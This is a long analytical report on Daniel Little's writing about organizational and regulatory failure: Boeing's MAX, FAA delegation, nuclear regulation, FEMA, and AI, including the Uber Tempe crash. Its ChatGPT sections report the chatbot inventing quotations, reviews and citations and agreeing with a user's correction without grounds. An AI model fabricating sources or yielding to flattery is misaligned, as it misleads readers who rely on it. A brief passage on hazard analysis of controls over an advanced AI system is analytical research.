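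Later investigations supported most of this. Indonesia's accident investigators reported in October 2019 that MCAS depended on a single sensor and that the manuals did not mention it. In September 2020, the majority staff of the US House transportation committee blamed Boeing's technical assumptions and secrecy, and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. They found that a Boeing engineer had asked in 2015 whether the failure of one sensor could set off MCAS. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and judged the result catastrophic. Some of the Boeing engineers who worked on the FAA's behalf knew about that session, but the staff found no evidence that anyone told the agency.

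That finding complicates Little's account of a deferential FAA, because Boeing also withheld information from the agency. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, the company admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA staff who decided how much training the MAX required. A jury later acquitted the one pilot prosecutors charged. A tougher agency would have asked more questions, but Boeing could still have misled it.

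Little's point about manufacturing fits the crashes least well. Ethiopia's investigators blamed the faulty sensor reading on electrical defects from the factory, but the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) thought a bird had probably hit the sensor. The point fits the January 2024 accident much better, in which a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight because Boeing workers had not put back four bolts.

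He also said little about the airlines. A repair shop in Florida had miscalibrated the Lion Air sensor by about 21 degrees, and the airline's mechanics did not catch the error. Another crew had struggled with the same fault the day before, yet the aircraft flew again. The NTSB criticized the Ethiopian report for neglecting the crew's performance. Poor maintenance and reporting are also organizational failures, so these findings fit Little's general thesis, but they spread the blame beyond Boeing and the FAA.

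### Whether manufacturers should certify their own aircraft

The usual case for delegation is that it frees the FAA's limited staff for the most critical work, draws on the industry's expertise and gets new aircraft to market sooner. Downer makes a stronger case in *Trust and technology*. To judge a complex design, an engineer needs tacit knowledge, which people acquire by working on something and cannot fully write down. Regulators lack this knowledge, so they have to delegate technical questions and judge whether the manufacturer's people deserve trust. If Downer is right, a bigger budget would help the FAA only up to a point. Delegation is also common outside aviation. Brookings cites a Department of Agriculture rule that moved parts of hog inspection from government workers to slaughterhouse employees.

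Little replies that delegation creates an inherent conflict of interest, since the engineers' careers depend on the company whose product they evaluate. He cites a 2011 government audit in which FAA engineers doubted the integrity of one delegate, who had taken the manufacturer's side against FAA rules on a fuel system. This is a good reason to distrust delegates, but it doesn't show that the FAA could manage without them. It is a better argument about who should appoint them and protect them from their managers. MCAS is also a weak example for Downer's side, because someone with the current figures didn't need years at Boeing to see the danger of letting one vane control the tail.

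Little returned to the subject in *Regulatory delegation at the FAA* (2019), after The New York Times reported how Boeing and its trade groups had shaped the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2018. The act required the FAA to hand over responsibility for almost every aspect of a new aircraft at the start of development. To take any of it back, the agency had to justify doing so with an investigation or inspection. The act also set up an industry-centered group to oversee the FAA's performance. A former FAA lawyer told the newspaper that the act "mandated regulatory capture". Little also describes the career of Ali Bahrami, who led the FAA office responsible for large aircraft, left to lobby for the industry, and came back as the agency's top safety official.

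The 2018 act cannot explain the crashes, because the FAA had approved the MAX under the earlier rules, but it shows that the industry could get what it wanted from Congress. Aviation and Airport Development Law, a legal blog, makes a similar point about the FAA act of 2012 and argues that critics were wrong to blame a captured agency. New leadership at the FAA would not help much if the law required the agency to defer to Boeing. Little is sure that delegation has gone too far, but he ends the post by admitting that expertise, funding and industry resistance would remain problems even if hostility to regulation disappeared.

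Congress changed course after the crashes, much as Little had hoped. The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020 kept delegation but required the FAA to approve the individual engineers who act for it at companies like Boeing. Supervisors who interfere with those engineers face fines. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, and the FAA must review the assumptions behind critical new systems before it delegates their approval. Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, where Boeing builds the MAX, had put language favoring delegation into the 2018 act, but she helped write the new one. This is some evidence that public attention can outweigh lobbying, at least after crashes that killed 346 people.

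The FAA had separately stopped Boeing from signing off individual new aircraft as fit to fly, for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In September 2025 it allowed Boeing to resume, with Boeing and FAA inspectors issuing the approvals in alternate weeks. It had also renewed Boeing's broader authorization for three years from June 2025.

### Nuclear plants, a bridge and freight trains

In the fall of 2001, inspectors from the NRC, the U.S. nuclear regulator, suspected corrosion at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio and prepared an emergency order to shut the reactor down. Senior officials held off, partly to protect the plant's finances, according to an inspector general's report described in SEJ's *U.S. Nuclear Regulator Lets Industry Write Rules*. When workers checked early in 2002, they found that corrosive fluid had eaten a football-sized hole into the steel of the reactor vessel,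 leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the coolant in. In 2004 GAO, the audit office of Congress, complained that the NRC had still proposed nothing to help it decide when to shut down a plant.

In *Testing the NRC*, Little relies on the book about Fukushima by David Lochbaum, Edwin Lyman and Susan Stranahan, who think well of the NRC's technical staff but not of the five commissioners above them. After Fukushima, a task force of the agency's own experts urged it to make plants prepare for accidents worse than their designs assume. The commissioners postponed this. In 2013 they also voted 3–2 to delay requiring a filter that would trap radioactive material if operators had to vent gas in an emergency. The filter would cost about $15 million, and the industry had argued that portable backup equipment would do more good.

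Rejecting an expensive filter does not by itself prove capture, since commissioners may honestly disagree about costs. Davis-Besse is better evidence, and so is an episode Little takes from Perrow. When the NRC began to inspect plants more strictly, the senator whose subcommittee controlled its budget called for cutting 700 employees, and the stricter inspections soon ended. Lochbaum concluded that "The NRC is as good a regulator as Congress permits it to be." Little adds that regulators can fail even without lobbying, because many nuclear engineers sincerely believe the technology is safe, and regulators who share that belief have little reason to look for trouble.

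Little calls the collapse of the Morandi Bridge in Genoa, which killed 43 people in August 2018, a textbook case of regulatory capture. Autostrade, the private company that ran the bridge, had far more staff and money than the ministry that oversaw it. The inspection firm belonged to Autostrade's parent company and had offices inside Autostrade, so inspection was delegated without even the safeguards that the FAA had. The state also collected nearly 600 million euros a year from Autostrade in taxes and fees, which gave it a financial reason not to scrutinize the company.

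Regulatory capture in the American freight rail industry affects everyday matters as well as disasters. In *Regulatory failure in freight rail traffic* (2023), Little discusses York, Alabama, where a stopped train once blocked the roads for more than ten hours. Courts strike down local rules on such blockages. The industry spent $454 million on lobbying over twenty years and has defeated proposals in Congress. Little also mentions the Norfolk Southern train that derailed near East Palestine, Ohio, in February 2023 and released toxic vinyl chloride. The likely cause was an overheated wheel bearing, according to the NTSB's preliminary report (Fortune, 2023). Michigan Public (2024) reports that no federal rule governs the spacing or maintenance of the trackside detectors meant to catch such faults. But the Progressive Policy Institute cites industry figures showing that derailment rates fell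 by nearly 30 percent between 2000 and 2023. Little acknowledges that the railways claim a better record, but he doubts that they will protect the public voluntarily when doing so conflicts with profit.

### FEMA, an agency that has to act

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) mostly does not regulate companies but responds to hurricanes and floods itself, so regulatory capture explains less of its failures. Little attributes its failure after Hurricane Katrina in 2005 to poor planning, incompetent executives, political direction from the White House and weak coordination, and says the same things could go wrong just as easily at the headquarters of United Parcel Service. Hostility to government also played a part. Little quotes Michael Brown, FEMA's director at the time, who had said that government's job was to make sure that someone provided services, not to provide them itself.

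An agency can improve only if someone tells it what went wrong. In *Auditing FEMA* (2019), Little discusses a Washington Post report that auditors at the Department of Homeland Security had found problems with FEMA's work in Louisiana and 11 other states, but that their boss, John V. Kelly, had told them to write "feel-good reports" instead. Little concludes that only independent auditors and a vigorous press can protect the public from such concealment. In this case the auditors acted before the press did. According to Government Executive's *Homeland Security Watchdog Issues Unusual Retraction of 13 FEMA Reports* (2019), the inspector general's office withdrew the reports in a document dated 23 May, two weeks before the Post's story appeared.

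## Little on ChatGPT, and his account of failure applied to autonomous systems

In January 2023, Little spent an evening with ChatGPT, a chatbot OpenAI had released about two months earlier. It runs on a large language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce text. Little had thought the excitement overblown and the answers mere strings of sentences without coherent meaning, but on 21 January, in *ChatGPT as an academic writer*, he announced that he had changed his mind. He had asked about FEMA's failure after Hurricane Katrina, Socrates's military service, Rousseau and the philosopher Charles Peirce, and each time he got a few hundred words of clear summary within seconds. He suggested that the real power of such a model might be as a "large-scale knowledge aggregator".

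He also had serious doubts. ChatGPT's answers cited no sources, so a reader could not tell an accurate statement about Peirce from a wild misconception. Little's longest test concerned *Neighbors*, Jan Gross's book about the massacre of Jews by their Polish neighbors in the town of Jedwabne in 1941. ChatGPT first put the dead at over 300. It gave a range of 300 to 1,600 only after Little objected that he had read of more than 1,000. When he asked for citations on Poland's libel laws, it listed three press articles. He first commented only that the list contained no academic literature, then added in a separate note that the articles appear not to exist, although their supposed authors do.

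ChatGPT also credited a famous photograph of a boy in the Warsaw Ghetto to a Jewish photographer, Henryk Ross. Little replied that he thought German photographers under the SS commander Jürgen Stroop had taken it, and ChatGPT then agreed. Such corrections are of little use to anyone who does not already know the answer.

ChatGPT's false evenhandedness about the Holocaust troubled Little most. An answer about other massacres by Poles ended with advice to consider all perspectives and "avoid any form of broad generalization", which Little called morally bankrupt. A historian has to decide whether a Holocaust scholar is more credible than a nationalist politician who wants to clean up his country's reputation. The same answer did describe the Kielce pogrom of 1946 and state that Poles had murdered Jews elsewhere too. Little did not want chatbots to make ethical judgments for people, but he did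 not want history told with strict neutrality between good and evil either. He left open how a chatbot could avoid both.

The next day, in *Ten paper topics in philosophy and history framed by ChatGPT*, he asked ChatGPT ten essay questions that a professor might set. He thought most of the answers surprisingly good, including the one on FEMA, which he considered a possible outline for a very good university paper. The FEMA answer blamed poor planning, weak coordination and a lack of leadership, much as Little had, but did not mention political direction from the White House, which was part of his own explanation. He guessed that a student could use such answers to do 10 to 20 hours' work in two, and called the tool a "performance-enhancing drug". He judged one answer completely off base. It described *The Ant Trap*, the philosopher Brian Epstein's book on the nature of social facts, as a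 cognitive scientist's book about intelligence and the brain.

Little was much harsher on 27 March, in *ChatGPT makes stuff up*. He had asked ChatGPT for quotations from his own book *Confronting Evil in History* and received five, with page numbers. None was in the book, and ChatGPT placed one on page 97, although the book has 68 pages. He then asked for reviews of *A New Social Ontology of Government*. ChatGPT produced three, attributed to suitable scholars and journals, but all were fictitious. Little concluded that ChatGPT was "unreliable all the way down" as a source of knowledge. He imagined a journalist printing invented remarks about the war in Ukraine attributed to Vladimir Putin.

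### Whether ChatGPT had analyzed his book

One of the ten January questions was about the main argument of *Confronting Evil in History*. Little judged the answer an accurate, publishable summary. The book had come out only in October 2022, and he knew of no reviews or descriptions of it beyond the publisher's blurb, so he inferred that ChatGPT had analyzed the text itself.

This was almost certainly wrong. Little himself pointed out in March that ChatGPT's training data ended in 2021, so it should have had no access to the book. He did not go back to explain the January summary, but ChatGPT could have produced it without the book. According to the summary, evil comes from social structures and group pressure as well as from wicked individuals, and ordinary people can commit terrible acts. Many books on atrocities argue this, and a well-read person could have guessed it from the title and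 the author's field. The summary contained no chapter, historical case or phrase that only a reader of the book would know.

ChatGPT also seems to have guessed when it answered about *The Ant Trap*. Epstein's book came out in 2015, so the training data could well have included material about it, but ChatGPT described a different book with complete confidence. Its answer about Little's book looks like the same kind of guess, but happened to be close. In March, Little found a much better test by asking for exact quotations, which nobody can guess.

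### Whether predicting words rules out reasoning

Little explained the invented quotations by saying that ChatGPT has only one capability. Given a string of words, it picks another word that often went with that string, or with parts of it, in the training text, then repeats the process. He inferred that the system has no criterion of truth and does not base its answers on evidence or reasoning.

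The description was too simple even in 2023. Most thirty-word questions have never appeared before, so there are no frequencies to look up. The model calculates a probability for each possible next word, using billions of numbers adjusted during training. This doesn't explain what the calculation amounts to. For example, the best way to predict what comes after "347 times 28 equals" is to multiply. OpenAI had also trained ChatGPT on people's ratings of its answers, which didn't depend only on how common the word sequences were.

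Little rejects the step in Demeulenaere's individualism from what a thing consists of to how one must explain it. His own inference about ChatGPT resembles that step. By the same standard, the fact that a chatbot writes one word at a time does not settle whether it reasons.

Results from 2026 are strong evidence that language models can reason, at least if one judges reasoning by what it achieves. In October an OpenAI system refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture that the time needed to solve a certain logic problem must grow exponentially with the problem's size. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the result came with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. No training text contained this proof, and merely plausible sentences would not have passed the check. Little was writing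 about a far weaker system, and he may have been right about how badly it reasoned. But his argument was about word prediction in general, so it also covers today's language models, which still produce text piece by piece.

He could fairly reply that Lean supplied the criterion of truth from outside. No such checker exists for a claim about Rousseau. Philosophers also disagree about what happens inside the models. Some attribute the models' success to human-like capacities and others to shallow pattern matching (Millière and Buckner, *The Philosophy of Language Models*, 2026).

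Little's practical warning about sources has held up better than his theory. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court cases involving material that AI invented, mostly false citations. It had several hundred entries by the end of 2025. In January 2026 GPTZero, a company that sells tools for detecting AI text, reported about 100 invented citations in some fifty papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. These were only about one percent of the papers it had scanned, but experts had written them and reviewers had approved them.

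### Little's later posts on AI

In *A conversation with Gemini about Orwell's Road to Wigan Pier* (2025), Little called himself "cautiously more impressed" by Google's Gemini, which searches the web and cites sources. He questioned it at length about George Orwell's 1937 book on poverty in northern England and thought the answers would make a good introductory lecture for students. When he asked for the passage about a young woman clearing a blocked drain, Gemini supplied text attributed to the first chapter, but the words came from Orwell's diary, by way of a blog. Little took this as a sign that Gemini had no access to the book and was compiling secondary sources.

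This is the only error Little points out in the conversation, but there is at least one other. When he asked what Orwell says about accidents and mine safety, Gemini answered that Orwell does not go into much detail. But Orwell discusses accidents at some length in the third chapter, where he reports that about one miner in 900 dies each year and one in six is injured. Little did not correct the answer, although he has written about industrial accidents for years.

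Little gave more systematic advice in *Artificial intelligence tools for historians* (2025). Historians often face archives too large for anyone to read, such as the official records of the Qing dynasty. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program finds relevant documents in a chosen collection and a language model bases its answer on them, so the historian can check the answer against those documents. Little explained that this substantially reduces fabrication but does not eliminate it, and that mistakes in indexing the archive carry over into the answers. He recommended the tools for exploration but saw nothing in their design to suggest high reliability.

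A month later he relaxed this standard. In *The consequences of a trillion dollars* (2025), a post about cuts to Medicaid, the American health program for people on low incomes, he printed in full a summary he had requested from Gemini, without the critical comments he had once written between ChatGPT's paragraphs. But he did label the summary as Gemini's and link to an expert analysis. His next ten posts, up to late November 2025, are about politics, race and sociology.

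### The Tempe crash

Little does not seem to have written about autonomous vehicles or about surveillance capitalism, the business of profiting from personal data. This analysis applies his four kinds of cause to a case he did not choose, so the conclusions are this report's and not his.

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo with Uber's automated driving system, and an operator sat at the wheel to take over if necessary. The NTSB reconstructed the seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

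| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The radar detects Herzberg, and the system classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The classification keeps changing between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object |
| 1.2 | The system recognizes that a collision is imminent and begins a one-second delay |
| 0.2 | The delay ends, an alarm sounds and the car begins to slow gently |
| 0.02 | The operator takes the steering wheel |
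| 0 | The car hits Herzberg at 39 miles per hour |

The system failure was in the software. Uber's engineers had not allowed for pedestrians outside crosswalks, so the system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Each time its classification of her changed, the software also stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it did not detect that she was steadily crossing the road. This is a modest example of Perrow's complex interactions, because changing a label in one part of the program disabled the forecast in another. The engineers had added the one-second delay because the system raised many false alarms, and braking hard for no reason is also dangerous. Uber's software therefore delayed its response to a true reading, unlike MCAS, which had acted on a false one.

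The organizational causes are at least as clear. Volvo had built automatic emergency braking into the car, but Uber switched it off whenever its own system was driving, partly because the two radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated the crash in 20 variations, and its braking system avoided Herzberg in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result, but such evidence is rare. At Texas City, for example, nobody could measure what better management would have achieved.

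Uber had also reduced the crew from two operators to one about five months before the crash. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the footage. The test division had no safety manager and no formal safety plan.

The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked away from the road for about a third of the trip, including most of the last six seconds. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors and attributed them to an inadequate safety culture. Prosecutors charged only the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

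Little would probably reverse the NTSB's order of causes, and there is a good argument for doing so. People monitor a machine poorly when it seldom needs their help, and Uber relied on one operator as the last safeguard and rarely checked that the operator was paying attention. But Uber's other operators worked under the same managers and did not kill anyone, so the objection based on Texas City's many uneventful startups also applies here.

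Little's category of regulatory failure has to be broadened somewhat to cover Arizona. Most of the weaknesses he lists, such as capture and too few inspectors, presuppose an agency with rules to enforce, but Arizona had hardly any rules for test cars. In 2016, California revoked the registrations of Uber's cars because the company had refused to apply for a testing permit, and Arizona's governor then publicly welcomed Uber. The federal government only invited companies to submit assessments of their own safety. A state competing for an industry may never create an agency to regulate it.

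Little's account also fits Herzberg's role in the crash poorly. The NTSB counted her crossing outside a crosswalk, while impaired by drugs, as a contributing factor. The behavioral shortcomings Little describes are those of people who run a technology, such as the staff of a refinery, where a fence keeps everyone else out. A car on a public road has to respond to people who never agreed to follow its operator's procedures.

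### Regulation of driverless cars since the crash

American carmakers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards. This goes further than delegated certification in aviation, because no federal agency approves the design before sale. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can investigate defects and order recalls afterwards. Since 2021 it has also required companies to report crashes involving automated driving, although it relaxed the rules in June 2025. Unlike Little's case studies, the reports cover firms that have had no disaster. But companies do not have to report how many miles their vehicles drive, so the reports alone are not enough to tell which firm is safer.

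States decide whether driverless cars may operate on their roads, and California requires permits. In October 2023, a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later and accused the company of withholding the part of the video that showed the dragging. Cruise later admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash. As with Boeing, the regulator depended on the company for the facts, but here its power to suspend permits let it take the cars off the road quickly.

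A California law that took effect in July 2026 lets police send a notice to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule, since there is no driver to ticket. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 requires government authorization before a self-driving vehicle goes into use, and makes a licensed company responsible for how it drives. The government plans to bring the full system into force in 2027.

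### Accident theory and other AI systems

Several researchers have studied AI using the theories that Little draws on. In *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, Macrae complains that researchers have seldom studied systematically how social and organizational conditions contribute to AI failures. He sorts the sources of risk in the Tempe crash into structural, organizational, technological, epistemic and cultural ones. The epistemic sources concern what people know and fail to know about a system. Little's account has no separate category for these, though they matter for software whose makers cannot fully predict how it will classify what it detects.

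In *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023) use Perrow's theory to argue that AI systems are already complex and will become tightly coupled as more of them act directly on one another's output, so a normal accident will eventually happen. This is plausible for programs that trade or control equipment without waiting for a person. It fits the ChatGPT of 2023 poorly, because that system answered one user at a time and its invented quotations could do no harm until somebody believed them. Readers could take as long as they liked to check the quotations, so the coupling was loose.

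Vaughan's normalization of deviance fits chatbots better. The security researcher Johann Rehberger (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, argues that companies are coming to trust the output of language models because nothing terrible has happened yet, although they know attackers can manipulate it. NASA's managers reasoned in much the same way about foam strikes. Rehberger's evidence is weaker than Vaughan's, because he is predicting a disaster and she worked from the records of one.

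Leveson's approach is perhaps the most practical, since engineers can apply it before anything goes wrong. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Simon Mylius (2025) applies her method to a proposed scheme for keeping an advanced AI system under control. The analyst lists the ways each control could fail, for example by coming too late, and then looks for possible causes. Mylius found causes that a less structured analysis might miss, but this was an exercise on paper.

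Roel Dobbe (2025) also draws on Leveson's tradition. In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, he objects that experts look for the dangers of AI inside the models and neglect the organizations that build and use them. The criticism applies to Little's post of March 2023. Little traced the invented quotations to the way a language model works, but did not ask what OpenAI's testers had found before the release or who at the company could have delayed it. He does ask such questions about the refineries and aircraft he discusses.
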